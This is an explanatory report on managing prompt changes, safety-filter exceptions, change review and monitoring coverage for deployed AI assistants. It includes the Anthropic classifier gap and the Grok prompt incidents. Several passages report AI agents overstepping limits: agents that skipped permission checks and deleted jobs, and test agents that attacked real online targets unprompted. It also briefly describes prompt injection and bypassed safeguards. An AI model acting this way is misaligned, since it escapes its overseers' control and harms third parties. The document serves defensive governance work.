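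*Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (Li, Masri and colleagues, 2025) argues that Git is a poor fit for prompts because it tracks files and lines. Of the 24,800 public prompts studied, 10.1% were exact duplicates, and only 5 of the 67 repositories that served as prompt collections named any authors. Most of these prompts were examples for others to reuse, so a company's live prompts may be better organized. The researchers recommend storing each prompt's author, intended use and context in a machine-readable form.

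A prompt registry is a service that stores prompts outside the application's code and supplies them when the application runs. Despite its name, it isn't a register of patches. Langfuse's *Prompt Version Control* describes a typical design, in which each version has a number and people attach labels such as "production". The application fetches the version labelled "production", so moving the label to another version changes the live prompt without a new software release. Databricks' *Prompt Registry* has movable labels too, and lets staff who aren't engineers edit prompts in a web interface. Langfuse's *Prompt management at scale* recommends storing the model and its settings with the prompt so that they change version together.

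Such a service can show which version is live now, but the shop also needs a record of when people moved the label to find out which was live last Tuesday. The registry also stores whole prompts, so a version with forty instructions may have only one commit message, such as "Update refund wording".

A configuration database stores the settings of running software in one central place. It suits thresholds and flags, which are short values that programs look up, but it often has no natural place to record the reason for a value.

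Governance inventories catalogue whole systems, and some include an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's parts. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Izzo, 2026) presents a program that generates these lists from datasets, model weights, training pipelines and software dependencies. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) includes fields for a model's purpose, contact and licences. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a version for agents that would add a hash of the system prompt, a short code that is computed from the prompt's text and changes whenever the text does. A new hash shows that the prompt has changed, but not what changed in it.

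For a company of the shop's size, a structured file next to the prompt in source control is probably enough. One pull request can then change a prompt line and its register entry together, and a reviewer can see if the entry is missing. A nightly export can add the filter settings to the file, and the inventory needs only a link to it.

### Compiling a prompt from parts

Shared instructions cause trouble when every team keeps its own copy. In a post on Google's developer blog, *Building scalable AI agents with modular prompt transpilation*, Mahesh (2026) proposes keeping each set of instructions in its own file and using a program to build the complete prompt. A main template lists the files to include and can contain variables and conditions.

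Mahesh's example is an agent that investigates technical failures. Its template includes shared files on safety and tool use, a variable for the environment and a setting called "allow_remediation". If the setting is on, the finished prompt lets the agent recommend repairs but requires human approval for destructive actions. If it is off, the prompt limits the agent to inspecting and explaining. The finished prompt is plain text with no conditions, so a reviewer can read exactly what one configuration contains.

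The build checks for missing files, undefined variables and circular includes, so the team can fix these errors before they reach customers. The team commits the finished text to source control alongside the parts. At each later change, the system rebuilds the text, and the build fails if the result differs from the committed copy. When somebody edits the shared safety file, the reviewer can therefore see how the complete prompt of every affected product will change.

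This check only compares two things inside the repository, so it can't ensure that the text there is exactly what runs in production, although Mahesh writes that it does. An employee could still deploy last month's file or edit the live prompt in a console. Mahesh also recommends letting agents fetch some instructions while they work, and those wouldn't be in the compiled prompt. To check production, the shop has to compare the compiled text with captured requests. The post gives no figures on whether the method reduces errors.

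### Comparing versions by structure

Programmers normally compare two versions of a text line by line. If somebody moves the shop's approval patch to the top of the prompt and changes "a member of staff" to "a manager", the comparison shows a deletion in one place and an addition forty lines away, and the reviewer has to notice that both are the same instruction. If somebody only changes where the lines break, a simple line comparison can mark whole paragraphs as new.

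Mason's tool turns the prompt into a tree of sections, which contain paragraphs, lists and single directives. It then computes two hashes for each item: a word hash from its text, and a position hash from its type, depth in the tree and place among its neighbours. The tool reports an item as modified if only the position hash matches, as moved if only the word hash matches, and as added or removed if neither matches.

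Mason compared versions 2.1.50 and 2.1.71 of Claude Code's prompt in this way. The newer version had twelve sections, while the older had none. The share of the prompt about tools fell from 35% to 13% because Anthropic had moved tool definitions into a separate field of the request. A line-by-line comparison of the system prompts alone would show these definitions as deleted, although the model still received them.

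Because of the method's definitions, adding a rule at the top of a list may make the tool report changes to every rule below it, even though those rules have only moved. If an instruction has both moved and been reworded, neither hash matches.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* compares sentences instead. It first matches identical sentences that have kept their order, then treats identical text found elsewhere as moved. When one sentence replaces another, it counts the change as a single rewording if the edits affect at most half of the longer sentence's length. That threshold is a convention, and a heavily reworded instruction still appears as a deletion and an addition, so somebody has to decide whether it is the same patch and should keep its identifier. Neither method measures importance, so deleting "never" from a rule looks like a very small edit.

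Comparing the text of a prompt between releases reveals changes that tracking its length can miss. Across the five agents in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, releases added 306,176 characters of instructions and removed 263,685, so the net growth of 42,491 hid most of the change. Occasional snapshots can miss changes too. Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380, and the next release restored the definitions a day later. A monthly capture would probably have missed this, so the shop should capture every release.

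### How registers go wrong

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts. xAI blamed several lines in its system prompt, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison found that this instruction didn't appear anywhere in xAI's published prompt history. The company updated its public repository by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. xAI's internal records may have been better than this public copy, but a register kept by hand can fall out of date in the same way.

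The remedy is a program that captures live requests and exports the live settings every day, then compares them with the register. It can find live text that has no entry, which may be an emergency fix that nobody recorded, and entries that have no live text, which may be patches that somebody deleted by accident. If the shop's software also labels each response with the configuration that produced it, the program can check real traffic as well as test requests.

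An entry can also match production but combine several changes made in one edit. Tafreshipour and colleagues found that the most common combination was a new instruction and a rewording of existing text. Suppose the commit that added the approval patch also shortened the assistant's greeting. If the register has one entry for the whole commit, a manager who reverses it to fix a refund problem also brings back the old greeting. Each change that somebody could reverse separately needs its own entry, with a shared commit number to show they were made together.

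Finally, a register can collect information that shouldn't be in it. Captured requests may contain customers' names, addresses and orders, and sometimes passwords or access keys that a developer put in a tool description. Complaints pasted from the support system can contain personal details too. Deleting this information later may not help, because source control keeps old versions. The capture script should therefore insert its placeholders before it saves anything, and entries should link to tickets instead of quoting them. The shop should also limit who can read the entries on filters, because an attacker who read the knife patch's entry would learn which violent messages will get through.

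## Granting and tracking exceptions to safety filters

Every safety filter blocks some legitimate requests, and the people whose work it interrupts ask for exceptions. Several filters in a row wrongly block more requests than any one of them would alone. Suppose a message to the kitchen shop's assistant must pass five filters, each of which wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate messages. If the filters err independently, a legitimate message has a 95.1% chance of passing all five (0.99⁵), so together they block about 4.9% of legitimate messages. An agent that must send 50 such messages to complete a task would have only about an 8% chance of finishing without a wrongful block.

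Filters rarely err independently, because a message that one misclassifies is often misclassified by another. Five filters that each block 1% of legitimate messages would together block 1% if they all blocked the same messages, and 5% if no two ever blocked the same one. The total also doesn't show which customers are affected. Suppose 2% of legitimate messages are about knives, and each filter blocks half of those at random and no other legitimate messages. Each filter still has an error rate of 1%, and together they block only 1.9% of legitimate messages, but a customer who asks about a knife has a 97% chance of being blocked. Most customers would never notice the filters, but a knife-sharpening business could hardly use the assistant and would likely ask for an exception.

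Correlated errors weaken the protection that multiple filters provide. If each of five filters independently misses 10% of harmful messages, only one in 100,000 gets past them all. If they all miss the same messages, 10% get through and four of the filters add no protection.

Providers sometimes make a filter too broad on purpose. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When the classifier flags a question, the system passes it to Opus 5, which has weaker biology skills. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but it estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which reduced fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests.

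The improvement mostly helps people with everyday health questions and doctors with clinical ones. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, because the same knowledge can help make a treatment or a weapon. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could send identical text, so no classifier that sees only the text can distinguish them, and the provider needs to know something about the sender.

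Computer security has the same difficulty. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Fable 5 blocks penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems. Anthropic acknowledges that much of the blocked work is routine and professional, but it is keeping the restrictions until it can give access only to trusted users.

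### What providers offer

In October 2024, while it was still building its classifiers, Anthropic said it planned to judge applicants for exceptions on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use. It called this vetting a "compensating control", meaning a safeguard that makes up for relaxing another. By May 2025, Anthropic was manually checking whether each organization that wanted an exemption from its weapons classifiers was genuine, complied with Anthropic's policies and had good information security.

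Anthropic now has a more standardized scheme for security work. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated on 6 October 2026, describes three levels of access where there used to be one. An organization applies once, and Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. Anthropic grants the highest level that the organization's information supports. This avoids repeat applications, but it may give an organization more access than it needed for the task that prompted it to apply. Some blocks, such as the one on writing ransomware, stay in place for everyone. Cycode, a security company, reported when it joined the scheme that Anthropic adjusts only the blocks on high-risk work with clear defensive uses.

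Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* says that an approved exception is issued as a "grant", which takes effect only in the workspaces (separate areas of a customer's account) that the customer assigns it to. The customer therefore decides who in its organization gets the access. Suppose the kitchen shop hires a tester to attack its payment page and gets a grant for the work. Assigning the grant to the tester's workspace keeps the exception narrow, but assigning it to the workspace that runs the customer assistant would loosen the safeguards for all the shop's customers under the same approval.

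An exception can also take the form of a model name. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, and that Mythos is available only through trusted access. Changing "fable" to "mythos" in a configuration file may therefore move a product onto an exception, although the edit looks like a routine choice of model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes "future models" among those security teams can apply to use. A customer should find out whether an existing approval carries over to a new model, because whoever wrote the justification could not have assessed that model's abilities.

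Microsoft has separate application forms for changing filters and abuse monitoring, so a customer could have either or both turned off. It limits these changes to customers and partners who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program. For some advanced models, the criteria for turning off monitoring may be stricter.

| | Anthropic's classifier exemptions (May 2025) | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (2026) | Microsoft's modified guardrails |
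|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Users with a legitimate business need who pass manual vetting | Approved customers on paid plans, in the API console or on linked cloud platforms | Customers and partners with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible program |
| What the provider relaxes | Real-time classifiers for weapons | Some blocks on security work, at one of three levels | Filters, partly or fully |
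| What oversight remains | A watch for leaked access keys, among other measures | Stored data that Anthropic can review | Abuse monitoring, unless Microsoft has separately approved a change to it |

A user who had enrolled in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme wrote, in a post collected by bubbles.town, that Anthropic's program is similar. This is one applicant's impression and doesn't show how either company monitors approved users or renews their access.

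The rules for ending an exception are harder to find than the rules for getting one. Anthropic's 2025 report, which the company redacted for publication, covers access controls in two sentences and does not give a renewal period, grounds for revocation or the number of exempt users. Microsoft's registration page gives no renewal or revocation terms either. Such terms may appear in contracts or approval letters, and an operator should get them in writing before a product depends on the exception.

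### The gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) listed manual vetting of exempt users among the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk that Anthropic's models would help someone make known kinds of these weapons as "very low but not negligible". At the time, a large group of contractors was using the models without any blocking biological classifiers, and the vetting procedure had never covered these contractors.

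Anthropic first deployed models with bioweapon classifiers in May 2025. Until April 2026, these classifiers blocked nothing on human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to a model or rate its responses to produce training data. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed this in its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The fullest press account is The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

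The cause was a flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. On the contractors' traffic, it switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers flagged. There were therefore no alerts to investigate, and Anthropic could look for misuse only by going back to the stored conversations.

Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic wrote that many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. It added in a footnote that someone with harmful intentions could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer, who tests a model by trying to make it misbehave.

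Neither The Next Web nor the blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports how Anthropic discovered or closed the gap. In the same month, an outside tip led the company to a separate problem on the same platforms: a few contractors had obtained an access key they weren't supposed to have. Neither account reports that one discovery led to the other.

To look for misuse, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every human message from the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

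This is reassuring about ordinary contractors if Sonnet 5 missed few harmful messages, but it is weaker evidence about red-teamers. Anthropic says an attacker could have gained access by taking a red-teaming job, and that attacker's conversations would look like ordinary red-teaming. If 34 of the 378 red-teaming conversations had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time.

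Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, and it expects anyone building a biological weapon to need sustained help over weeks. Even so, it revised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, and acknowledged that the February report had not considered the feedback platforms. It also wrote that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right worry. He writes that if he heard somebody had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance the person had gone around them rather than jailbroken them.

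### Comparing the exception list with the traffic

Anthropic's vetted exemptions could have been in order throughout those eleven months. A list of approvals can't show an unapproved gap, so an auditor also has to measure *coverage*, the share of traffic that passes through the guardrail, and check whether the approved exceptions account for the rest.

Suppose the shop's provider bills it for 100,000 replies in one week, but the shop's output filter logged decisions on only 88,000, or 88%. The trade exemption accounts for 4,000 of the missing replies, leaving 8,000 with no approved exemption. The manager sorts these by access key and finds that they all came from the phone app, which its contractor had connected directly to the provider, so the filter covered none of the app's replies.

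The check works only if the total comes from somewhere other than the filter, such as the provider's bill or usage records. If the manager had counted only the replies in the filter's log, coverage would have come out at 100%, because a reply that bypasses the filter isn't in its log. Giving each product its own access key also helps the manager trace unexplained traffic to its source.

The filter must record every decision, including decisions to let a message through. If it logs only blocked messages, a week with no entries may mean either that nobody sent anything harmful or that the filter was off. Anthropic's contractors averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day. A daily count of classifier decisions for each platform would have shown zero against that figure, showing that the filter wasn't running long before anyone had to judge whether a particular conversation was dangerous.

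Counting isn't enough if a filter reaches a decision and the software then ignores it. The shop should therefore test every product and type of account each day by sending a harmless message that the filter is supposed to stop, then checking that it was blocked and logged. For the output filter, the message could ask the assistant to repeat an invented phone number. This kind of test also works on the provider's classifiers, whose logs the shop can't see. If the shop has an exception for security work, a harmless request that the classifier normally blocks should go through in the tester's workspace and be blocked in all the others.

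The comparison can also show that an exception is not in use. If all traffic from a customer on the exception list still goes through the filter, either the exception never took effect or the customer has stopped using it. The manager can probably withdraw it without interrupting anyone's work.

A manager who counts systems from a list of known products can miss new ones. Anthropic's February assessment left out a set of platforms. Starting from the provider's bill is safer because any product that sends requests on the shop's account adds to the bill.

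### Why a small share of traffic can matter a lot

Once all exceptions are on record, the share of traffic they affect is easy to measure, but it can badly understate how many harmful requests they let through. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests it checks, and the 1% of traffic that is exempt carries 20% of all harmful requests. The filter checks the other 80% and catches 95% of those, or 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of the total. The exceptions have raised the share of harmful requests that get through from 5% to 24%.

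In this example, an exempt request is about 25 times as likely to be harmful as a filtered one. That could happen because attackers look for routes without filters, and because exemptions tend to go to people who work close to the forbidden subject. Careful vetting makes exempt requests less likely to be harmful. If exempt users sent no harmful requests, the filter would still catch 95% of all harmful requests, with the exempt share of traffic unchanged at 1%.

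Operators can use the same arithmetic to decide where to spend effort. A filter that caught 99% of the harmful requests it checks would raise the overall share caught only from 76% to 79.2%. Halving the exempt users' share of harmful requests, from 20% to 10%, would raise it to 85.5%. In this example, a few days spent checking who needs an exemption may help more than months of work on the classifier.

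An operator can estimate the share of harmful messages that arrive on exempt routes by running the filter there in log-only mode, which records its decisions but doesn't block anything. Suppose that in a month the filter stops 760 harmful messages on the normal routes and flags another 190 on the exempt ones. If it detects harmful messages equally well on both, the exempt routes carry 190 out of 950, or 20%. Someone has to read the flagged messages before counting them, since these users probably got exemptions because the filter mistakenly flagged their ordinary work.

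Log-only mode requires separate switches for blocking and logging. Anthropic's internal-use flag controlled both, so turning off blocking also turned off the logs that would have shown what got through.

### What to record about an exception

An exception needs some fields of its own in addition to the usual register fields. When the manager writes up the trade exemption, she finds that restaurants only needed the courier's phone number, but the exemption had switched off the whole output filter, including the check for home addresses. After she narrows the exemption, its entry might look like this.

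| Field | Trade exemption |
|---|---|
| Named beneficiary | 46 restaurant accounts, listed by number; new trade accounts don't join automatically |
| Exact guardrail | The phone-number rule of the output filter; the home-address rule stays on |
| Justification | Restaurants need the courier's number to receive bulk deliveries |
| Compensating monitoring | The rule runs in log-only mode, and the head of support reviews any reply that contains another number |
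| Credential protection | Two-step login; the exemption stops at once if an account shows signs of theft |
| Expiry | 31 January 2027; the rule resumes unless the owner renews the exemption |

Writing down the justification also makes a better solution easier to see. If the output filter can allow a specific number, the shop can add the courier's number to the filter's allowlist and end the exemption.

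Naming each beneficiary of an exemption takes more work than exempting a category, but it means somebody has to decide on every addition. An exemption for "trade accounts" grows whenever somebody opens one, and a person could open one just to avoid the filter. Anthropic's internal-use flag had a similar weakness because it applied to any traffic that carried it, whoever the user was.

Software can also pass on an exemption. In another incident that ai.rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The company didn't log this employee's use of AI. Old instructions made the agent start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company now has controls that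 would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced further controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. An exception should therefore state whether it covers agents that the beneficiary's agents start.

The entry for an exception should name the exact rule and filter version it applies to, and list any other permissions that make the exception more dangerous. In a July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave models with reduced safeguards access to the internet. ai.rud.is reports that ten of 122 runs led to autonomous action against real targets online. In one, an agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project. Nobody had asked for these attacks, so checking the testers' honesty wouldn't have prevented them.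 The risk comes from having both permission to work without a filter and permission to use the internet, each of which may look reasonable to the person who approves it.

A trustworthy beneficiary can also lose control of an agent through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Anthropic judged it extremely unlikely that an attacker could get meaningful help with weapons work by hijacking an exempt agent this way. It argued partly that if people could reliably take over other people's agents, they would already be doing so on a large scale to get free use of the models, and nobody appears to have managed it. This is some evidence against mass hijacking, but it doesn't rule out a patient attacker targeting a single exempt agent.

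**Justification.** This field should describe the work that the filter blocked and include an example request that someone can rerun. "Business need" is too vague, because nobody could show that it had ended. The manager can test the example on each new version of the filter and withdraw the exemption once the request gets through. An update like Anthropic's August change to its biology classifier is a good time to retest every exemption from that classifier, because the update may have fixed some of the false alarms that led to them.

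The entry for each exception should state how much of the exempt traffic the compensating monitoring covers, because that share can be very small. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic checked some kinds of its internal traffic in full but only 0.2% of others. Random sampling at 0.2% has about an 18% chance of catching at least one of 100 related requests. That may be acceptable across all of a company's traffic, but exempt users are few enough that an operator can usually check everything they send.

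Monitoring also depends on storing data, because some attacks are visible only across many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic has caught several attacks made with stolen accounts or keys this way. Some customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing, and in April 2026 Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form excluded them from the security program. By July, Anthropic let them join through a separate exempt workspace with storage turned on. Customers can keep confidential work out of that workspace if they can't accept its being stored.

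An exemption is only as secure as the password or access key that carries it. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys, especially markets selling keys from exempt organizations. In the April 2026 incident, contractors who had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform used their key to reach models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks with no biological classifiers set to block content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of receiving a tip, so nearly all of the exposure came before then. An exempt key should work only for the products and network addresses that need it, so that a stolen copy is of little use elsewhere.

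**Expiry.** An exemption that continues until somebody cancels it will probably outlast its purpose, for the same reasons old prompt lines do. If exemptions expire unless renewed, the beneficiary has to ask again and somebody has to look at the current evidence. But with automatic expiry, a restaurant might lose the courier's number in the middle of a delivery. The shop can reduce that risk by warning the owner two weeks ahead and ending exemptions on a weekday morning, when staff are there to deal with complaints.

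## Reviewing a change before it ships, including urgent ones

A register shows which patches are in force, but it doesn't stop anyone from adding a bad one. In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed three public failures of its chatbot Grok on changes to Grok's instructions. According to xAI, an employee made the first change without asking anyone, and somebody got around the review to make the second. The third failure came from an update to other code, which brought back old instructions.

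### Three failures of Grok

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI removed it once users pointed it out. Several users saw the line, but only xAI has said who added it and why. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should because the prompts were open. The open prompts did let outsiders find the fault, but only after Grok had started giving filtered answers.

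On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about unrelated subjects such as baseball. CNBC got similar replies when it tested Grok, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and circumvented the review process for prompt changes. xAI didn't name the person, give the altered text or explain how they got around the review.

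A version of the altered text circulated, but it came from Grok's own replies, and a model's output about its prompt can be wrong. The claim that a "rogue employee" was responsible also came from Grok's replies, so it is no more reliable. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) raises the possibility that the change also affected answers on a different subject. The altered instructions reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives, which may be why its replies that month also questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust.

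A worse failure came on 8 July, when Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X. The web page *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that runs before the Grok bot on X, which added eleven disused lines to the bot's instructions. xAI experimented with the instructions to find the cause and blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) also quotes. One was the line about offending people who are politically correct. The other two looked like style advice and told Grok to reflect the tone of a post and to "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". xAI said the lines led Grok to go along with hateful posts when it should have refused.

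Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the same explanation, which confirms only that xAI gave it. xAI gave no test results. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that around the same time, over the 4 July weekend, xAI had also added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI didn't mention this line in its explanation. The eleven old lines may have caused the failure alone or in combination with the new one. To find out, someone would have to run the same posts with each set of lines removed in turn.

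### What xAI promised and what happened next

xAI announced new controls after the May and July failures. Some could block a bad change, while others could only reveal it once it was live.

| Promise | Blocks or reveals | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub (May) | Reveals | xAI published prompts, but a line it blamed in July wasn't in the public history |
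| Add checks so that employees can't change the prompt without review (May) | Blocks | No public evidence either way; the July lines came from a code update |
| Have a team watch for bad replies around the clock (May) | Reveals | The July update stayed live for 16 hours |
| Add processes before release (July) | Blocks, if a failure stops the release | xAI gave no details |
| Add tools for observing the running system (July) | Reveals | xAI gave no details |

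The record on publishing is mixed. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out the line missing from the public copy. But that copy did contain the new line about political incorrectness, and The Verge reported on it on 7 July, a day before the worst replies. According to a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI also published the details when it changed Grok 4's prompts to fix two later faults. One came from the July failure. When users asked Grok for its surname, it searched the web and found the meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

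The monitoring promise looks weaker. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but it didn't disable the bot until 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. xAI didn't say in its explanation who noticed the replies or who had the authority to act. A team watching replies all night can't limit the damage much unless somebody on duty can switch the bot off.

xAI said that it normally tested both the model and the complete Grok bot before release, including with the kinds of users found on X. It didn't say whether the July code update went through these tests. If it did, the tests missed the fault. If it didn't, perhaps nobody had thought of the update as a change to Grok's behaviour. A program that compared the finished prompt before and after the update would have shown eleven new lines, as long as its test request ran the same code.

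### Matching the review to what a change can affect

The kitchen shop can base its review procedure on *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under CM-3, its control on configuration changes, an organization must decide which types of change need control, review each proposed change, record the decision and keep the records. CM-4 requires it to analyze a change's likely effects before anyone makes the change.

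How much review a change gets should depend on what it could affect. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies, works this way. Its *Significant Change Notifications* (2026) sorts significant changes into four types by impact, starting with routine recurring ones. The shop could use three levels.

| What the change can affect | Example | Review before release |
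|---|---|---|
| The tone or layout of replies | A shorter greeting | One colleague and the standard tests |
| What the assistant tells or promises customers | The approval patch | An approver who knows the subject, an impact analysis, new tests and a staged release |
| What a guardrail lets through, what the assistant can do, or how the software assembles the prompt | Raising the violence threshold to 0.7, or the refund limit above £50 | All of the above, plus an approver with security experience and attempts to break the new version |

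The person who wrote a change shouldn't choose its level alone. Two of the three lines that xAI blamed would look like changes of tone, and a reviewer might have put them in the first row. So even a change to the greeting needs the standard tests, because the greeting is in the prompt for every conversation. If the change affects the results on refunds or safety, it moves to the second level.

### Taking one patch through the review

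Whoever writes the approval patch first records its reason and intended effect in the register. A second person then reads the whole finished prompt, because someone who saw only the new line would miss the older refund patch that contradicts it.

NIST describes a strict form of second approval called dual authorization, in which two qualified people must approve and implement selected changes. It suggests rotating these duties among staff to make collusion harder. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a similar system for access to model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. An employee must give a justification and get a second person's authorization when requesting access, and the permission expires automatically. That system doesn't cover prompts, but Anthropic announced separate controls for them in April 2026.

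The shop can set its code repository to reject any prompt change that lacks a second approval. It also has to take away most employees' permission to edit the live prompt in a web console. Otherwise, an employee in a hurry can skip the repository and its required review.

The impact analysis needs a wider scope than NIST's, which concentrates on security and privacy. The February instruction to Grok exposed no personal data and created no security vulnerability, so a reviewer who checked only for those problems could have approved it. For a prompt patch, the analysis should also cover whose answers will change, whether the change favours anyone, and which other subjects the wording might affect. Under the approval patch, for example, someone with a dangerous appliance might have to wait for a refund.

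Reviewers then turn those concerns into tests. NIST recommends testing in a separate environment that mirrors the live one as closely as practicable. Because replies vary, running each test once isn't enough. If the approval patch spoils one reply in ten, three trials have a 73% chance of missing the fault (0.9³), while thirty have about a 4% chance. Some trials should cover subjects that the patch doesn't mention, such as delivery dates.

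The next step is a staged release, in which a small share of customers get the new version first. Suppose the shop has 2,000 conversations a day and uses the new prompt for 5% of them, or 100 a day. A fault that affects 1% of conversations then has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in the first day and a 95% chance within three days, though someone still has to recognize it. For rarer faults, the main benefit of a staged release is that fewer customers encounter them before someone notices.

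The last safeguard is rolling back to an earlier version. NIST recommends keeping previous configurations for this purpose. The shop needs to keep the whole effective configuration, since an old prompt may behave differently with a new model or filter. If the provider has retired the old model, the shop can't restore the old behaviour exactly and needs another fallback, such as sending customers to staff.

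Staff should rehearse the rollback every few months and time it, with someone other than the usual engineer doing the work. The rehearsal should include a conversation that is already under way, because the model still reads its earlier replies, and a bad promise in one of them can influence it after the old prompt is restored. Staff should also store old prompt versions away from the code that builds the live prompt. At xAI, an unrelated update was evidently able to reach disused instructions.

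### Which controls block a change

A control can block a change only if the change must pass it to go live. Approval rules enforced by software meet this condition, as do limits on who can edit the live prompt and tests that stop a release when they fail. A written policy requiring approval relies on people following it. In May, someone got around xAI's review process.

Logs, published prompts, monitoring and the daily comparison with the register only reveal a change that is already live. They are still necessary, because any block may have a gap that nobody knows about. NIST also lists automatic responses to unauthorized changes, such as sending an alert or halting part of the system. These act after the change, but they could limit the harm to minutes. Staged releases also limit harm without fully preventing it, since a few customers do get the bad version.

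According to CSF Tools' *CM-3*, NIST's standard control sets for moderate-impact and high-impact systems both include testing before release, but only the high-impact set includes the automatic block on unapproved changes. A company could therefore follow the moderate set and still leave a single employee able to change its live prompt without approval.

NIST is also adapting the catalogue to AI. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) outlines a version for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts. The shop's assistant writes replies and makes promises, so its reviewers have to add the behaviour tests themselves.

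An auditor can check a block on unapproved changes by trying to get past it. With the director's permission, an employee skips the usual approval and changes one harmless word in the prompt of a test copy that has the same access rules as the live system. If the new word reaches the model, the block doesn't work.

### Urgent changes

Suppose that on a Saturday evening the shop's assistant starts telling customers that they can open a pressure cooker as soon as it stops hissing. Somebody could get burned before Monday's review. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) lets a provider make even a major change in an emergency like this without following the notification rules first. The provider must still follow its emergency procedures and notify everyone concerned, then supply the missing paperwork and complete the assessment.

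**Who may act alone.** The shop names two people who take turns being on call. Either can, alone, switch off the assistant or one of its functions, restore an approved version, or tighten a filter. Loosening a filter, granting an exception, or writing a new prompt line takes a second person, by phone if necessary. New prompt lines are included because their effects are harder to predict than those of a switch. In July, xAI disabled Grok's replies on X without affecting its other services, so it had a switch for that one product.

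On Saturday, the engineer on call makes the assistant pass all questions about pressure cookers to staff. The tool that makes the change records her name, the time, and the settings before and after. It won't apply the change until she has typed a one-line reason, and it immediately notifies the head of support. The tool records these details right away because she shouldn't have to fill in a full register entry while customers are at risk, and an entry written from memory on Monday could be wrong.

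An emergency change ends after 24 hours unless a second person confirms it. When it ends, the system usually returns to the last approved configuration. Here that would bring back the dangerous advice, so the software should instead switch off the whole assistant and send customers to staff. This is inconvenient enough that somebody will probably deal with the block before the deadline.

Within two working days of an emergency change, someone who didn't make it does the impact analysis and tests that the engineer skipped. The reviewer decides whether to keep, replace or remove the change, and whether it was really urgent. If an employee used the emergency path to avoid an ordinary review, the manager needs to know why.

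### What review costs

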